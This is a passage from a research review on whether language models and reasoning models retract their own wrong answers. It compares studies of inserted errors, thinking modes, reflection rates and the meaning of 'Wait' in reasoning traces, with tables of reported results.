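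A journalist about to print Hillary Clinton's name in a list of politicians born in New York would probably accept the risk of a mistaken retraction, because it would take only a few minutes of searching to resolve, while printing the error would be embarrassing. Someone asking out of passing curiosity might not. A mistaken retraction does more harm if the model replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, because the user is then misinformed as well as inconvenienced.

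Developers could reduce the number of correct answers a model retracts by using these methods only for subjects on which it is often wrong. They could also require higher confidence from the correctness probe before steering towards "false", which would preserve some correct answers but miss more errors. Yang and Jia report only one setting.

Fine-tuning may allow a similar adjustment. Yang and Jia aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong answers in their training data, which may have trained the models to judge their answers as if half were wrong. Training on nine right answers for every wrong one would probably make the models retract less often and suit them better to easier questions.

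## Do reasoning models retract when they should?

Reasoning models often write "Wait, no" and recheck an answer, but they seldom change it. They recover well from errors that a researcher inserts into their own turn, whereas standard models tend to continue from the error. When reasoning models reach a wrong answer themselves, they usually keep it after rechecking. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, so it is only a partial guide to what a reasoning model would do after wrongly answering a factual question with "Hillary Clinton".

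Yang and Jia did not test reasoning models. In a footnote, they explain that these models "frequently retract" but also "redundantly explore alternative answers", and that they were interested in cases where people want a fast answer. But exploring an alternative is different from retracting. A model can answer "Donald Trump", consider Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and return to Trump without ever rejecting him. Whether reasoning models retract when they should depends on how often reconsidering changes their answers, and whether the answers they change were wrong.

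### Errors inserted in the model's own turn

Tsui gave reasoning models the same test as standard models. The reasoning models' blind spots were small, and some were negative, meaning the model reached the right answer more often when the error was in its own turn.

The most informative comparison uses two Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning traces. This training is called distillation because it passes on the habits of a stronger model. The last column shows the blind spot of the standard Llama model of the same size.

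| Distilled model | Questions | Right answers, error in user's turn | Right answers, error in model's turn | Blind spot | Blind spot of standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Trivial | 90.6% | 46.2% | 0.490 | 0.829 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | School maths | 69.2% | 59.9% | 0.134 | 0.971 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Harder maths | 49.1% | 48.9% | 0.005 | 0.889 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | Trivial | 95.8% | 85.0% | 0.113 | 0.458 |
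| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | School maths | 88.9% | 91.6% | −0.031 | 0.689 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | Harder maths | 62.5% | 65.6% | −0.050 | 0.317 |

The average blind spot was 84.1% lower in the distilled models. With the error in its own turn, the larger distilled model solved 95.0% of the puzzles about objects that people swap, compared with 12.7% for the standard Llama 3.3 70B. It improved less on the other kind of logic puzzle, from 37.1% to 69.4%, and still had a blind spot of 0.233 there.

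The smaller distilled model still left more than half of the trivial errors in its own turn uncorrected, although it corrected nine in ten when the user made them. Long training on reasoning traces therefore does not always remove the blind spot, even when the model clearly has the knowledge to correct the errors.

The near-zero values for harder maths may understate reasoning models' blind spot, because Tsui capped each reply at 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model responding to a user's error has to start a new reply and may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, whereas the text inserted in its own turn already contains part of the solution. The cap could therefore lower accuracy on users' errors and make the blind spot look smaller. It had this effect on DeepSeek-V3, a standard model. When Tsui raised the cap to 4,096 tokens on the harder problems, the model's accuracy rose from 77.5%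 to 93.8% with the error in the user's turn, but only from 47.5% to 50.9% with the error in its own, so its blind spot grew from 0.39 to 0.46. Tsui reports results at the higher cap only for standard models.

A reasoning model's turn also has two parts, the reasoning and the answer that follows it, and Tsui's description doesn't specify which part contained the error. This matters because a model that encounters the error while reasoning still has to write an answer, so it can't stop there. If the error is in the finished answer, the user will read any correction.

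### One set of weights, two modes

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can either write a reasoning passage before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). Both modes use the same weights, and the chat template, the fixed text that marks out the turns, selects the mode. The table shows the share of correct answers when the error is in the model's own turn, averaged over Tsui's three question sets.

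| Model | Non-thinking mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 10.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 32.8% | 87.6% |

A lack of stored knowledge cannot explain these gaps, since each row describes a single set of weights. The extra room thinking mode gives a model to work out an answer is probably not the main reason either, because the same four models got 79% to 87% right in non-thinking mode when Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

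The result also complicates the idea that models fail to correct themselves because their training data contains few corrections. Qwen3's weights were trained on long reasoning, yet the tendency to self-correct does not carry over to non-thinking mode. Tsui suggests that the template leads the model into separate patterns of writing. If so, training on corrections has to include the kind of reply in which developers want them. With its reasoning switched off, a reasoning model may be as likely as an ordinary chat model to fail to retract "Hillary Clinton".

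### Reopening answers that were already right

Tsui's errors-only test cannot show whether reasoning models also abandon correct answers. Early work on "overthinking" came closer to testing this. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, counted how many complete solutions reasoning models wrote in each response to a maths problem. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote two to four in 76% to 80% of cases, depending on the problem set, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59% to 63%. One QwQ response contained 13. Both models tended to write more solutions to easier problems, and the extra solutions improved accuracy little.

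Yang and Jia base their remark about redundant exploration on these counts. The counts show that the models kept working after they had an answer, but not that they over-retracted, because a model that reaches the same answer a second time hasn't retracted anything.

On hard problems, models may give up on an approach too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied the same two models on challenging maths and found that they often dropped a promising approach early, with a word such as "alternatively". The models switched approach more often in responses that ended in a wrong answer. This is closer to over-retraction, since the abandoned approach might have worked. But the difficulty of the problems could cause both the switching and the wrong answers, so the link does not prove that switching caused the failures.

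### How often a second look changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to an answer when a reasoning model goes back over it. They gave eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, problems from five sets of maths problems and collected 3,427 responses from each model. Another language model marked every line of the reasoning that stated a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94%.

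Kang and colleagues call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. They compared the answers before and after each reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

That 2% is a share of all reflections, not a retraction rate, and most reflections start from an answer that is already right. For example, a model might reflect 1,000 times, 850 times on a right answer and 150 times on a wrong one. If it fixes 20 of the wrong answers, corrections make up 2% of its reflections, but it has fixed 13% of the wrong answers.

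Another of their experiments gives a rough rate for one model, Qwen3 8B. A small classifier monitored the model's reasoning and stopped it at the first possible answer. The table compares accuracy with and without this early stop. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the difference in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. This estimates the share of wrong first answers that reflection normally corrects, after subtracting any right answers it spoils.

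| Problems | Stopped at first answer | Full reasoning | Wrong first answers repaired, net (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

These estimates are probably too high, because the classifier will sometimes have stopped the model before it had really given an answer. Stopping early lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average. When Kang and colleagues compared first and final answers directly, reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. The Math500 figure is also based on few errors.

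Even so, the pattern makes sense. On Math500, the easiest set, the model can solve nearly every problem, so a wrong first answer is often a slip it can catch. On the competition problems, it may be unable to find a better answer. Unlike Yang and Jia, Kang and colleagues also counted errors that the model could not refute, so the low rates on hard problems partly reflect a lack of ability.

Reasoning models seem to lose few right answers by reflecting. Fewer than one reflection in ten changed the answer, and every model was more accurate after reflecting. Reopening a right answer mainly makes the output longer. Reflections took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens. Kang and colleagues cut Qwen3 8B's output by 24.5%, with a loss of 2.9 points of accuracy, by using a second classifier to choose which problems got more reflection. This supports Yang and Jia's complaint for someone waiting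 for a quick answer, but the complaint is more about delay than lost answers.

These figures also leave out retractions in reflections that end with the same answer. If a model writes "Wait, that's not right", repeats the calculation and gets the same number, Kang and colleagues count the answer as unchanged. Reasoning models can therefore retract often, as Yang and Jia say, and still rarely change their answers.

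### Inserted errors and the model's own

Tsui seems to disagree with Kang and colleagues about why reasoning models score well. Tsui suggests that they gain partly by correcting errors that a standard model would have kept. Kang and colleagues, who compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, attribute almost all of the gain to better first answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 4.6 points and the contribution of reflection rose by 0.3.

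The studies disagree partly because they count different things. If a model spots and fixes a mistake halfway through a calculation, before stating any answer, Kang and colleagues credit the first answer, so their method would miss many such corrections.

The errors differ too. Tsui used inserted errors, and standard models corrected far fewer of their own errors than inserted ones. The same may well be true of reasoning models. If so, their small measured blind spots overstate how well they catch their own errors.

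Training results support this. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning traces for about 6,000 problems. For each problem they had one trace in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, and another in which it only confirmed right answers. They made five training sets in which the share of correcting traces ranged from none to all. The share had no clear effect on the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one, which stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen.

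Tsui's fine-tuning on correction traces, by contrast, cut Llama's blind spot by about three quarters. The two results are compatible if training on any kind of reasoning trace teaches a model to recheck its work, and rechecking is enough to reveal an inserted error but often not one the model made itself. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, even the traces without corrections were full of rechecking, so the experiment did not compare reflection with no reflection.

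Another experiment varied the amount of reflection in the training traces by cutting them off at the first, second and later answers, up to the sixth. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on the longest traces scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and reflection for 0.3.

All of these measures require the model to find the right answer, so a model that rejects one wrong answer and moves to another gets no credit for the retraction. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama only to judge each answer, and it then retracted most of its wrong ones. It might be easier to teach a reasoning model to make a similar judgement than to correct its answers successfully.

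### Does "wait" mark a real check?

Researchers often use keywords to find reflection in a model's reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), for example, uses "Wait" and "But" in English. This method is convenient, but a keyword shows only that the model has begun something that looks like a check.

The word "Wait" is not a reliable sign of correction, because a model can write it and still return to the same answer, or correct an error without any word of doubt. In Tsui's tests, QwQ 32B began 77% of its continuations of the harder maths errors with "Wait,". Qwen3 14B in thinking mode most often began its continuations of those errors with "Therefore,", which normally carries an argument forward, yet it recovered from most of the errors across the three sets.

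*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), an essay on self-correction as a figure of speech, argues that nothing inside the model corresponds to a change of mind. On this view, "wait, let me reconsider" helps only because the words make other lines of reasoning more probable. This fits the finding that a standard model corrected its error when a program, rather than the model, added "Wait" to its reply.

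Boggia offers no measurements to support the stronger claim that there is no inner counterpart, and some evidence counts against it. In Gemma 3 27B, the hidden states just after an answer predicted whether the model would later reject it. A reasoning model could have a similar signal that makes "Wait" more likely after a doubtful answer.

Kang and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, as Chen and colleagues had found with complete solutions. If doubt were the main trigger for reflection, the models should reflect most on hard problems, where they are most often wrong, so much of their reflection is probably habit. The comparison is not perfect, because a model working on a hard problem reaches its first answer later and may have less room left to reconsider it.

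The belief probe that Yang and Jia used on standard models could help settle this. A researcher would use it to score each answer in the reasoning passage just before the model writes its next word. If answers followed by "Wait" score lower than the others, the word reflects some assessment of the answer. If the scores are the same, the model is writing "Wait" without first assessing the answer, and any real check comes afterwards.

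### What the user gets to read

If a reasoning model rejects Hillary Clinton as an answer while it is still reasoning and replies "Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez", the reply contains no retraction and doesn't need one. This is better for the user than a reply from a standard model that names Clinton and then retracts that answer.

The reasoning protects the user only if the reply follows it. Kang and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at a possible answer and had it write its reply immediately. The reply gave a different answer in less than 0.5% of cases. This was an easy test, because they had selected traces in which the model kept returning to the right answer. The result suggests that once a model has settled on an answer in its reasoning, its reply will repeat it.

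That is reassuring when the answer is right. When it is wrong, the reply is the last chance to retract it, but the studies of reflection examine the reasoning passage and offer little evidence about the reply. The closest evidence comes from *HalluHard*, which counted the false references that models repeated after already giving them. With thinking switched on, the count rose for GPT-5 but fell for GPT-5.2, so thinking did not consistently stop models from repeating their errors.

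### Factual questions

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) points out that most research on overthinking has dealt with science and technical subjects, especially mathematics. Factual questions are different because a model cannot reason its way to a birthplace it has never learned. Davidson and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not help with basketball scores. Sadi and colleagues tested three models, two of which can reason before they answer, and none corrected errors that probably came mostly from missing knowledge.

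Reasoning should help more with questions like the one about New York politicians, because the model can write out Clinton's birthplace and compare it with the question before answering. Working step by step had already helped GPT-4 and ChatGPT in the same way with the questions about senators.

Reasoning models therefore probably give fewer wrong answers that they could refute, but this doesn't show whether they retract the ones that remain. A model that reasons first and still replies "Hillary Clinton" has either not recalled her birthplace or not acted on it, and its reasoning may now include an argument for the wrong answer. Neither Tsui nor Kang and colleagues tested errors of this kind, and Yang and Jia's retraction test covers only standard models.

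Such a test could adapt Yang and Jia's continuation datasets. With an openly available model, a researcher could let the model finish its reasoning, place one of its earlier answers at the start of the reply, and let it continue. The researcher would then need to record whether the model considered the refuting fact in its reasoning and whether it retracted the answer in its reply.
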